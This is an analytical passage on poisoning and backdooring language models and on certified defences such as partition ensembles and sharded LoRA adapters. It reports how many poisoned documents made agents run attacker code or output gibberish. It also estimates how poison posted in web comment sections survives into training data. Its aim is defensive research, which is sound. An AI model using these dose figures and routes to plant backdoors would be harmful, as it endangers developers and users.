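| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% | 2.2% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0% | 0% |

The headline rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This measure makes the attack look stronger than a single try would. For the ordinary path, about half of individual tries succeeded.

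In the run with 2,500 documents, the command appeared for 14 of the 1,000 test prompts (1.4%) and in about 22 of 32,000 tries (0.07%). It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the model did have a backdoor, but a very weak one. The attack did slightly worse in the run with 20 times as many documents, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

Chance may also explain the odd result for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where 50,000 documents beat the average for 500,000. Even at 0.1%, the three seeds for the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20% with the rare string. The smaller corpus might have helped too, but one run isn't enough to tell.

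The attack failed completely in all five runs with 250 documents, which covered both triggers and all three model sizes, though not every combination. It seems safe to conclude that 250 documents of this kind are not enough for this behaviour at these sizes. For the ordinary path, the trigger behind the 92.7% figure, there are no published results between 2,500 documents and about 500,000, so the number needed could be anywhere in that 200-fold range. For the 4-billion model, which has no run at 2,500 with this trigger, it could be lower still.

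The count is uncertain for two more reasons. A different design of poison, at the same 0.1%, reached only 3.2% with the ordinary path on the 4-billion-parameter model. If designs can differ that much, a better one might need far fewer documents. Poisoned documents also differ in length. They average about 200 tokens in Hu and colleagues' corpus and 1,680 in the gibberish experiments, so Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contained roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. Neither experiment tested the effect of length separately.

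Anthropic remarks that an attacker who is guaranteed to get one web page into the training data could make that page bigger. A partition ensemble's certificate still counts the bigger page as one document, and the page can affect only one member model, provided that the developer assigns whole pages to shards before cutting them into pieces for training.

Hu and colleagues also found that attack success rose with model size in every configuration, which suggests that larger models may need less poison for the same result. Their largest model has only 4 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation, but defenders can't safely assume that 500,000 is a lower limit for bigger agents.

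### From web pages to training documents

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An attacker on the web first has to get it through the developer's collection and filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely text posted in public comment sections is to get through. They worked on copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training datasets, and never posted anything to a live site.

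About 3.4% of roughly 182,000 sampled pages had comments. Where they inserted text in place of a comment, it survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time. Filters for format, language and quality then let through 5.5% of what was left. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013, \text{ or } 0.13\%.$$

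At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. By the same arithmetic, getting 500,000 documents in would take nearly 400 million attempts, which looks impractical by this route.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Many sites block automated comments in ways that don't show in a saved copy of the page, which would make the true rate lower. An attacker who targets pages that tend to pass the filters could do better than by choosing pages at random. The filters came from a single open dataset, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

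Developers sometimes have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the poison that causes gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. The gibberish attack, which has the best-established count of poisoned documents needed, may therefore be one of the easier ones to clean out.

Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. This isn't a backdoor, because it shifts the model's preference in general and needs no trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest pretrained model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns from clean examples to follow requests, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest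 kept less than 15%.

The poison faded more in larger models here but came through more strongly in Hu and colleagues' agents. The trigger may explain the difference. Clean training often touches on how a model compares products but hardly ever includes the trigger, so it has less chance to overwrite what the model learned about the trigger. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in so many other ways.

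### Realistic budgets and the ensembles they require

The table below gives the smallest ensemble that could certify against each of the main counts. The sizes are for a unanimous vote and an attacker who only adds documents, since an altered document may count twice.

| Stage and behaviour | Poisoned examples or documents | Result in a single model | Minimum number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter: filter passes hostile prompts | 15–25 | Complete success at 15 (7 billion parameters) or 25 (1.5 billion) | 31–51 |
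| Fine-tuning: harmful answers | about 50 | Up to about 80% success | 101 |
| Fine-tuning: switch of language | 50–90 | More than 80% success | 101–181 |
| Adapter: agent leaks credentials | about 1,000 | Often at least 90% success | 2,001 |
| Pretraining: gibberish | 250 | Success at every size tested, before any fine-tuning | 501 |
| Pretraining: agent runs attacker's code, rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, one run | 5,001 |
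| Pretraining: agent runs attacker's code, ordinary path | about 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts in 32 tries | about 1 million |

The attacks in the table each succeeded against one model trained on all the data, while an attacker facing an ensemble has to corrupt many models at once. Their counts are still the natural benchmark for a certificate. Ghitu and Wicker's ensembles of 20 models can certify against at most nine poisoned examples, fewer than any count in the table.

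Certifying against a count in the table may not be enough, because attackers may be able to place more documents than they need. Someone who knows that an ensemble is certified against 250 documents can try to place 300. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker who tries a million pages could expect to get about 1,300 documents into the corpus, and certifying against those would take at least 2,601 models. For fine-tuning data, the developer may have a firmer basis for a limit. If no outside contributor supplies more than 100 examples, 201 unanimous models are enough to certify against any one contributor acting alone.

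The last row would require a million models, which is infeasible. But 500,000 documents is just the number Hu and colleagues tried, and the attack may work with far fewer. Runs with the ordinary path at 5,000 to 50,000 documents would show whether certifying against a dangerous agent backdoor takes closer to the 5,001 models in the row above or to a million.

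## What is lost when the training data are split among hundreds of models?

Each of 501 member models trains on about one five-hundredth of the text, and this shortage of data is a bigger obstacle than the computing power needed for 501 training runs. If a developer splits the data for a 13-billion-parameter model this way and keeps the usual ratio of data to model size, each member has only about 26 million parameters. The ensemble also can't certify a fact that appears in only a few training documents, however good its members are.

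### How large a model can one shard support?

A larger model needs more text to make good use of its size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computing power. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much computing power as training an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of a large set of exam questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

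The rule has held up well. The original paper was ambiguous about how to count parameters, and the possible counts differ by up to 15%. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with three of these counts and got a ratio close to 20 tokens per parameter each time.

A second rule of thumb gives the computing power. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. Training a model with $P$ parameters on $T$ tokens therefore takes about

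$$C \approx 6PT$$

operations. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this with a detailed count for six models and found differences of 10% or less.

The largest model in the gibberish experiments has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 501 shards leaves about 519 million per shard. At 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model of about 26 million parameters.

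These members are cheap to train. With $S$ of them, each has $1/S$ of the parameters and $1/S$ of the tokens, so the total is

$$S \times 6 \times \frac{P}{S} \times \frac{T}{S} = \frac{6PT}{S}.$$

The single model takes about $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The whole ensemble takes about $4.0 \times 10^{19}$, or 501 times fewer, entirely because its models are tiny.

To get 501 members as good as the original, the developer would have to give each one 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of its own. The members can't share text, because a poisoned document in two shards could change two votes. The total is about 130 trillion tokens and $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

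In November 2025 Ai2 (2025), a non-profit research institute, released the open model Olmo 3 with its full training set of 5.9 trillion tokens. The larger version, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens according to FriendliAI's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B*, which takes about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the formula above. The full-quality ensemble of 13-billion-parameter models would therefore need about ten times the computing power used for Olmo 3 32B and 22 times the text in Ai2's collection. Computing power is also the easier of the two to increase. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 paper on training with limited data, notes that computing power grows much faster than the supply of web text.

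Splitting Olmo 3's own training data gives a better result than splitting 260 billion tokens. Each of 501 members would get about 11 billion tokens, enough for about 549 million parameters. That is close to the smallest model in the gibberish experiments, which had 600 million. Training all 501 would take about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, 58 times less than the single model. (The saving is smaller than 501-fold because Ai2 trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, far more than the rule suggests. Developers often do this to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.)

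The developer has to divide the data for every stage of pretraining. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page lists a main dataset and two smaller ones of about 100 billion tokens each. Dividing one of the smaller datasets among 501 members would give each member only about 200 million tokens. If the developer instead gave every member the whole of both smaller datasets, a single poisoned document in them could affect all 501 votes.

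### How much worse would the members be?

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their work, recovered more exact constants from the paper's source files:

$$L(P,T) = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{P^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{T^{0.2849}}.$$

The constant at the front is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having limited parameters and limited data. The replication found that the formula fitted the original data poorly and proposed new constants:

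$$L(P,T) = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{P^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{T^{0.3658}}.$$

The table shows both versions applied to single models and to individual members of an ensemble. The last column gives the perplexity, $e^L$. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Models | Parameters each | Tokens each | Total operations | Estimated loss | Perplexity |
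|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 billion | 260 billion | $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.07–2.10 | 8 |
| 501 | 26 million | 519 million | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 4.29–4.44 | 73–85 |
| 501 | 13 billion | 519 million | $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.20–3.32 | 24–28 |
| 501 | 13 billion | 260 billion | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.07–2.10 | 8 |
| 1 (Olmo 3) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.90–1.97 | 7 |
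| 501 | 549 million | 11 billion | $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.70 | 15 |
| 501 | 32 billion | 11 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.37 | 11 |

The 26-million-parameter members would be very poor language models. Their exact loss is uncertain, because the smallest model in the fit had about 42 million parameters and the smallest training set had 5 billion tokens, ten times the size of these shards. The 549-million-parameter members fall inside the fitted range, and the two formulas agree on them to two decimal places. (Olmo 3 itself lies outside the range at the other end.)

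The rows with full-size members on small shards show how much of the damage comes from the shortage of data. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is meant to make efficient use of compute, and a developer who is short of text can choose larger members than it recommends. If each member has 13 billion parameters and trains on 519 million tokens, the ensemble takes as much compute to train as the single model, and the estimated loss falls from about 4.4 to 3.3. Making the members even larger would hardly help, since the formulas give a loss of 3.0 to 3.2 even with unlimited parameters.

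For Olmo 3's data, full-size members reach an estimated loss of 2.37, which by either formula is about the loss of an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens. So if the developer keeps the total computing power for training the same, splitting the data into 501 separate shards is roughly equivalent to replacing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter one. This estimate is less reliable than the one for the smaller members, because it applies the formula to models with three times as many parameters as training tokens. Such an ensemble would also be very expensive to run.

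All of this assumes that 501 members are enough, which is true only if the vote is unanimous. At a vote margin of 0.2, certifying against 250 poisoned documents takes 2,505 members. Each would get 2.2 billion of Olmo 3's tokens, enough to train a model with about 110 million parameters, and the estimated loss would rise to about 3.4.

The formulas describe individual members, but a majority vote can be more accurate than the members are individually. Wang and Feizi measured how much accuracy voting recovers on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with the photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They used smaller members as the number of shards grew, so that the computation per image fell roughly in proportion.

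| Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,000 | 52.5% | – |
| 3 | 427,000 | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 320,000 | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| 7 | 183,000 | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| 9 | 142,000 | 15.4% | 23.6% |
| 16 | 80,000 | 10.9% | 18.3% |

Voting recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. With 16 shards, which can certify against at most seven poisoned images, the ensemble was about a third as accurate as the single model.

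Accuracy fell much less on an easier version of the task. When Wang and Feizi counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top 100 guesses, accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 shards. Language modelling probably has a similar mix of easy and hard parts. Small members could agree on grammar and common phrases but fail on specialised questions, so an average loss may hide large differences between prompts.

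### Getting more from each shard

Each model in the ensemble can train on its own shard for many epochs, or even be a small ensemble itself, as long as it casts one vote and uses no data from other shards.

Such methods can get considerably more out of a small dataset. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines repeated passes over the data, stronger regularization (which discourages a model from memorizing its training text), larger models and ensembling. On 200 million tokens, the combination matches the baseline with 5.17 times less data as computing power grows without limit. *q0* (2026), which trains a varied population of models for hundreds of passes over a fixed dataset, reports a 12.9-fold gain.

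If the 5.17-fold gain carried over to the Olmo 3 shards, 11 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 57 billion. With the 12.9-fold gain, they would be equivalent to about 140 billion, which is still less than 3% of the text available to the single model. The extra passes would also use up much of the computing power that small members save.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A cleverer defence might not need to divide the data so finely. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that no defence can do much better than partitioning. Suppose the best possible learning method needs $n$ clean examples to answer a particular question reliably, and the defender has $N$ examples, some of which may be poisoned. The conjecture is that the number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate is at most of order

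$$\frac{N}{n}.$$

"Of order" means up to an unspecified constant factor. The conjecture is that an attacker who knows what clean data look like and can add and remove examples needs, on average, at most a constant times $N/n$ changes to make the defender's answer no better than a random guess.

Intuitively, if $N/n$ of the $N$ training examples are poisoned, a random draw of $n$ examples contains one poisoned example on average. The defender then can't count on finding enough clean examples to learn the task.

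A partition ensemble comes close to this limit. It can make $N/n$ shards of $n$ examples each, so that every member has just enough data to be reliable. If the vote margin is $m$, the certified radius is about

$$r \approx \frac{m}{2} \cdot \frac{N}{n},$$

which differs from the conjectured limit only by a constant factor. This formula follows from the voting proof and doesn't depend on the conjecture. The conjecture adds the claim that other defences face the same limit.

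Wang and colleagues proved that claim for three simplified tasks. In the first, the examples already fall into $k$ clear groups and the learner only has to learn each group's label. This takes about $k$ examples, and poisoning about $N/k$ training examples is enough to defeat any defence. The second task is pure memorization of unrelated facts. In the third, each class is a round, bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, and the learner has to find the nearest centre.

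They also proved two more general results about telling two possible worlds apart. If the data in the two worlds differ by a small total variation distance $\delta$, a learner needs at least about $1/\delta$ examples to distinguish them. An attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing, on average, $\delta N$ of the $N$ training examples. The number of examples needed and the share that must be poisoned are again inversely related. But these results don't prove the relationship for every task, and nobody has proved the conjecture for language models.

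Defences that classify an image by looking up its nearest neighbours in the training data seemed to be a counterexample to the conjecture, because they tolerated far more poison than a partition ensemble when the required accuracy was low. If the conjecture is right, such a defence must contain a learning method that needs less data. Wang and colleagues built a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same image features, used it for the members of a partition ensemble, and got similar robustness. This result supports the conjecture, though only in one case.

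The practical advice is to look for learning methods that need less data. Wang and colleagues used data augmentation, a standard technique that randomly alters the training images. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, each member of the ensemble then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the ensemble could have twice as many members, and its certified robustness doubled. On German traffic signs, certified robustness more than tripled. By the same reasoning, a fivefold gain in data efficiency for language models could raise the certified radius about fivefold, if the vote margin stayed the same.

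The relation between $N$ and $n$ also means that a larger corpus helps the defender. Suppose each member needs 10 billion tokens to learn a task and the members always agree. A corpus of 260 billion tokens is enough for 26 members and a radius of 12. With 5.5 trillion tokens, the defender can train 550 members and certify against 274 poisoned documents. If the gibberish attack still needs only about 250 documents at that scale, the certified radius exceeds that number once the corpus passes about 5 trillion tokens.

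This advantage disappears if the attacker's documents make up a fixed share of the web. The developer also has to use the additional text to train more members, while competitors use it to train a better single model. The figure of 10 billion tokens is only an illustration, and a task that needs 260 billion tokens per member would still require a corpus of 130 trillion.

### Facts found in only a few documents

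Some answers can't be certified to a radius of 250, however large the corpus is. An answer with that radius would stay the same after the deletion of any 250 documents, including honest ones, so an answer that depends on 250 or fewer documents must have a smaller radius.

Suppose that only ten documents in the corpus mention where an obscure poet was born, and that deleting them would change the ensemble's answer. The radius of that answer is then at most nine, and improving the models or adding more can't raise that limit.

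Deletion matters even if the attacker can only add documents, because the defender cannot prove that the attacker didn't add the ten documents about the poet. A method that only counts documents cannot distinguish ten honest pages about a little-known person from ten pages that invent one. That requires outside knowledge, such as which publishers to trust.

A fact must depend on more than 250 documents, but that is far from sufficient. With 251 supporting documents, it would reach only about 198 of 501 shards, and it would need about 3,400 on average to reach them all. Exact copies don't help, and an encyclopedia article reaches only one member. Hoffmann and colleagues' training data included about 6 million Wikipedia documents, so each of 501 members would have seen about 12,000 of them.

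Seeing a fact once or twice is usually not enough for a model to learn it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

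Rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents and changed little on those with few, most of which the model had already got wrong. This is good evidence that accuracy depends on the documents themselves. The document counts are rough, though, because in a sample the researchers checked by hand, only a third of the "relevant" documents contained enough information to answer the question.

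Partitioning divides each of these counts by 501. The largest BLOOM model would probably know a fact with 10,000 relevant documents, but each member would have only about 20 of them. Many of the trivia questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in one widely used corpus, which would leave between 0.2 and 200 per member.

A vote among members that are usually wrong can still produce a certificate, provided their wrong answers are spread across many options. If a quarter of 501 members answer correctly and no wrong answer gets more than 5% of the votes, the margin is 0.2 and the radius is about 49. Raising the radius to 250 at the same margin would take 2,505 members. But each would have only about four relevant documents instead of 20, so fewer would answer correctly.

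The members' small size is a further disadvantage. Even on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters, which is about the size of a member trained on an Olmo 3 shard under the 20-token rule. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. On a scale from zero to one, scores were about 0.08 lower for a topic with a tenth as much literature. In three of the four model families they compared, scores were about 0.22 lower for a model with a tenth of the parameters.

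A 501-fold reduction is 2.7 tenfold steps. If these slopes held that far, thinner data would lead to a loss of about 0.2 points and smaller models to a loss of about 0.6. This extrapolation is rough because Smith and colleagues compared topics with literatures of different sizes, not models trained on different amounts of text. Still, it suggests that making members larger than the 20-token rule recommends would recover some of the lost knowledge.

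Repeated passes over a shard may help less with facts than with general fluency. In experiments described in *Facts in Stats* (2025), models could recall a fact after fine-tuning only if they had been trained on it in several wordings, and more paraphrases helped considerably. Training on one document a hundred times doesn't supply that variety. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked when a model learned and forgot individual facts, and found that the number of mentions alone didn't explain the pattern.

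The ensemble may still answer a rare question correctly, but without a useful certificate. Suppose ten members have learned that the poet was born in Ravenna, and the other 491 spread their guesses so widely that the runner-up gets only four votes. Ravenna wins by six votes, with a certified radius of two. If 200 of the others guess Rome instead, the ensemble answers Rome, and this wrong answer has a radius of 94. A developer could train the members to answer "I don't know" when they haven't learned a fact. That answer might then win with a large radius, which would at least protect users from invented facts.

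The members could also look facts up in a reference collection. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three passages retrieved from Wikipedia with each question, accuracy improved at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts. But the training certificate wouldn't cover the reference collection, and a poisoned page in it could mislead all 501 members.

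## How much do small adapters cut the cost of training the ensemble?

For an ensemble of 501 members built on a 7-billion-parameter model, adapters cut storage from about 7 terabytes to about 4 gigabytes, plus one copy of the shared model. They save much less computing power, because even without them, fine-tuning an ensemble takes about as much as fine-tuning a single model. Sharing a pretrained base also eases the shortage of data, since no member has to learn language from only a five-hundredth of the text. But the certificate then covers only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor in the base can affect every member.

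### How a LoRA adapter works

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them, so each fine-tuned model takes up as much space as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and learning a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and only $q$ columns, and $A$ has $q$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer chooses $q$, the rank of the adapter. (Most papers write the rank as $r$, but here $r$ is the poisoning budget.) The adapter has $q(d+k)$ parameters, compared with $dk$ in the original matrix.

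With a rank of eight and a matrix 4,096 numbers wide, $A$ reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to eight, and $B$ expands those eight back to 4,096. The correction can therefore respond to only eight features of the input, but Hu, Shen and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 numbers wide. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapters have no effect at first and every member starts out identical to the base.

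A square matrix of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million parameters. A rank-8 adapter for it has $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ parameters, which is 256 times fewer. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, and the developer adapts two such matrices in the attention part of each layer, where the model relates tokens to one another. The 64 adapters have about 4.2 million parameters in total and take up 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

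| What each member stores | Parameters | Size | Size for 501 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 TB |
| Rank-8 adapter, two matrices per layer | 4.2 million | 8.4 MB | 4.2 GB |
| Rank-8 adapter, all matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model | about 22 million | about 44 MB | about 22 GB |

The adapters also need one copy of the base, which takes 14 to 16 gigabytes.

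The last row is probably the better guide to a real system. The AI company Thinking Machines compared adapters with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) and found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the other large matrices, even with about the same number of parameters. The row scales down the company's parameter count for a rank of 256. Even so, 22 gigabytes is a trivial amount of storage for anyone who can run a model of this size.

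### Memory, storage and computing power

Training normally needs much more memory than running a model, because the hardware has to hold several extra numbers for each parameter being trained. With an adapter, it holds these only for the adapter's own few parameters. Hu, Shen and colleagues used adapters to reduce the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The members of an ensemble can also train one after another on the same hardware, so training 501 members needs no more memory at any moment than training one.

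The saving in computation is smaller. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these work out how each weight should change, and with an adapter the developer can skip those two for the frozen weights. For a square matrix of width $N$, Thinking Machines counts $3N^2$ multiply-and-add steps per token in full fine-tuning and $2N^2 + 6Nq$ with an adapter of rank $q$. At a width of 4,096 and a rank of eight, the adapter takes 67% as many steps. In practice, Hu, Shen and colleagues measured 32.5 tokens per second on each processor with full fine-tuning and 43.1 with an adapter, which shortens training by about a quarter.

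This saving of about a third applies equally to a single model. Splitting the data does not itself add to the total training compute, because each of the $S$ members trains on a separate $1/S$ of the examples, so together they process the dataset once, as a single model would. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) makes the same calculation for sharded fine-tuning, with each of $n$ models using $1/n$ of the compute of a full run. A developer with enough storage for full copies of the model could therefore train the whole ensemble without adapters, with about the same compute as one ordinary fine-tuning run.

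The totals match only if the developer shortens each member's training in proportion to its shard. Ghitu and Wicker did this in their smaller alignment experiments, where a single model trained for 5,000 steps and each of 20 members for 250. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) trained 500 models, one for each user's data, for 20 steps each. This took 10,000 steps in total, compared with at most 800 for their single model trained on everyone's data. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) lists higher training costs as a drawback of using more shards, which is true if every member needs some minimum number of steps regardless of how little data it has.

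Even a tenfold increase in compute would be practical in most cases. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model without adapters on 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about $10^{18}$ operations. Pretraining the 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiments took about 20,000 times as many.

Small shards also suit adapters. Thinking Machines found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but fall behind when the data hold more information than the adapter can store. By a rough estimate, a network can store two bits per parameter, and memorizing text takes about one bit per token. The 4.2-million-parameter adapter could then hold about 8 million tokens, far more than a shard of 100 examples would normally contain. The adapter's size is therefore unlikely to limit a member's accuracy nearly as much as having only 100 training examples.

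### Five hundred adapters that choose tools

Ghitu and Wicker tested an ensemble of this kind on agents that call external tools, such as a payment program. They kept the 150 most common tools from a public dataset of tool calls, which left 50,000 training examples. They split these into 500 shards of 100 examples and trained a rank-8 adapter on each. The base model was OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open, instruction-tuned model with about 1 billion parameters. Training and setting up the ensemble took less than two hours on one GPU, or about 14 seconds per member.

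The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of test cases, compared with 40% for the base without fine-tuning. The certificates were for validity: Ghitu and Wicker treated every other valid tool call as a harmful output and calculated how many changes to the training data an attacker would need to produce one. The median was 249, or 0.5% of the dataset. (As Ghitu and Wicker define the radius, the proof covers one change fewer, 248.)

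A median that high requires almost all of the 500 members to agree in at least half of the test cases. The colour-photograph classifiers agreed far less, with a margin of about 0.04 at 250 shards, although each had 200 images to learn from. The shared base presumably explains the difference, because a model that can already interpret a request and a tool's description has little left to learn about matching them.

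Members that share a base can also agree because their adapters have learned little. If the adapters learned nothing, the 500 members would be identical copies of the base, so they would vote unanimously and every answer would have the largest possible radius. Ghitu and Wicker saw something similar in their alignment experiments, where members often fell back on the same stock refusals later in a reply and the certified radii rose. A large radius is therefore useful only if accuracy has improved too. In the tool experiment, accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, so the adapters had clearly learned something.

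A second version of the experiment supports this reading. Ghitu and Wicker froze the first 13 layers and adapted only the last three, mainly to make the ensemble faster to run. These members stayed closer to the base, so they should have agreed more if agreement came only from the base, but the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy fell to 54%. A radius of 163 corresponds to a vote margin of about 0.65. At that margin, certifying against 250 changes would take about 770 members. Each member would train on only 65 examples, which would probably reduce the margin further.

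The figure of 249 is a median, so up to half of the test cases may have smaller radii, some perhaps much smaller. Unlike the radii in Levine and Feizi's results, this median includes wrong answers, since a call can be certified and still be wrong. Because 67% of calls are correct and half of all calls have a radius of 249 or more, at least 17% of calls must be both correct and certified at that radius, but the published figures don't give the exact share. Accuracy also measures only the choice of tool, so an agent could call the right payment tool with the wrong account number and still be counted as correct.

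A replacement normally counts as two changes, so 248 changes may cover only 124 replaced examples. The dataset averages 333 examples per tool, so an attacker who could rewrite all the examples for a typical tool would be well over that limit. A developer who uses such data therefore needs to ask how many examples any one outsider can influence.

Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. A developer would want this comparison most, because the alternative to an ensemble is normally a single fine-tuned model, not the base model. If the single model also reached about 67%, training an ensemble instead would sacrifice almost no accuracy, but if it reached 90%, the ensemble would lose most of the benefit of a large dataset.

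### What other work on separate shards adds

Some evidence on this missing comparison comes from exact unlearning, which has a different purpose but almost the same design. When someone asks a company to delete their data, exact unlearning produces the model the company would have had without that data. The standard method trains separate models on disjoint shards and combines their outputs, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) adapted this method to language models in a form that trains fewer parameters.

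Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation*, compared the two options on a small scale. They fine-tuned a language model to predict whether a person would like a given book or film, using either one adapter trained on all 1,024 examples or four adapters trained on 256 each, whose predictions they averaged. The score is the chance that the model ranks a liked item above a disliked one, so guessing would score 0.5. Splitting the data barely changed the score for books (from 0.674 to 0.673) but lowered it from 0.743 to 0.704 for films, even though there were only four shards, which could certify against at most one poisoned example.

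They also varied the shard size for books, using a method that merges the adapters. Scores were about the same with 512 and 256 examples per shard, but dropped noticeably with 128. Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble members still worked with 100, so no single minimum applies to all tasks. A developer would have to find the minimum for each task by experiment, which requires the single-model baseline.

Merging means averaging the adapters' weights to get one adapter, which avoids running every member on every prompt. It also invalidates the certificate, which relies on a poisoned member changing only its own vote. When weights are averaged, a single adapter with extreme weights can change the merged model by any amount, so the number of poisoned shards no longer limits how much the model's output can change.

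Simple merging also loses accuracy when there are hundreds of models. Kuo and colleagues merged models trained on facts about 200 fictitious authors, and the merged model did no better than the base model. Their largest test used 2,500 adapters trained on Reddit users' comments. The adapters took up 95 gigabytes, where full models would have taken about 7 terabytes. The adapters reached 86% accuracy when each was used on its own user's comments, but simply averaging them into one adapter reduced accuracy to 59%. Kuo and colleagues recovered most of the loss by storing a small mask for each user, which selects the weights that matter for that user. This works when it is known whose data a prompt belongs to, but an ordinary chatbot prompt doesn't include that information.

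Another technique from this field, grouping similar examples into the same shard, is unsafe for a different reason. Hu, Wang and colleagues used it to raise the score of their merged model for books from 0.650 with random shards to 0.683. But their grouping depends on the whole dataset, so one inserted example can shift the groups and move other examples between shards. Kuo and colleagues point out that this also defeats exact unlearning, because deleting one person's data could change all the groups. A developer could avoid the problem by fixing the groups in advance from trusted data. However, the ensemble members would then become specialists, and specialists in other subjects may not vote for the right answer.

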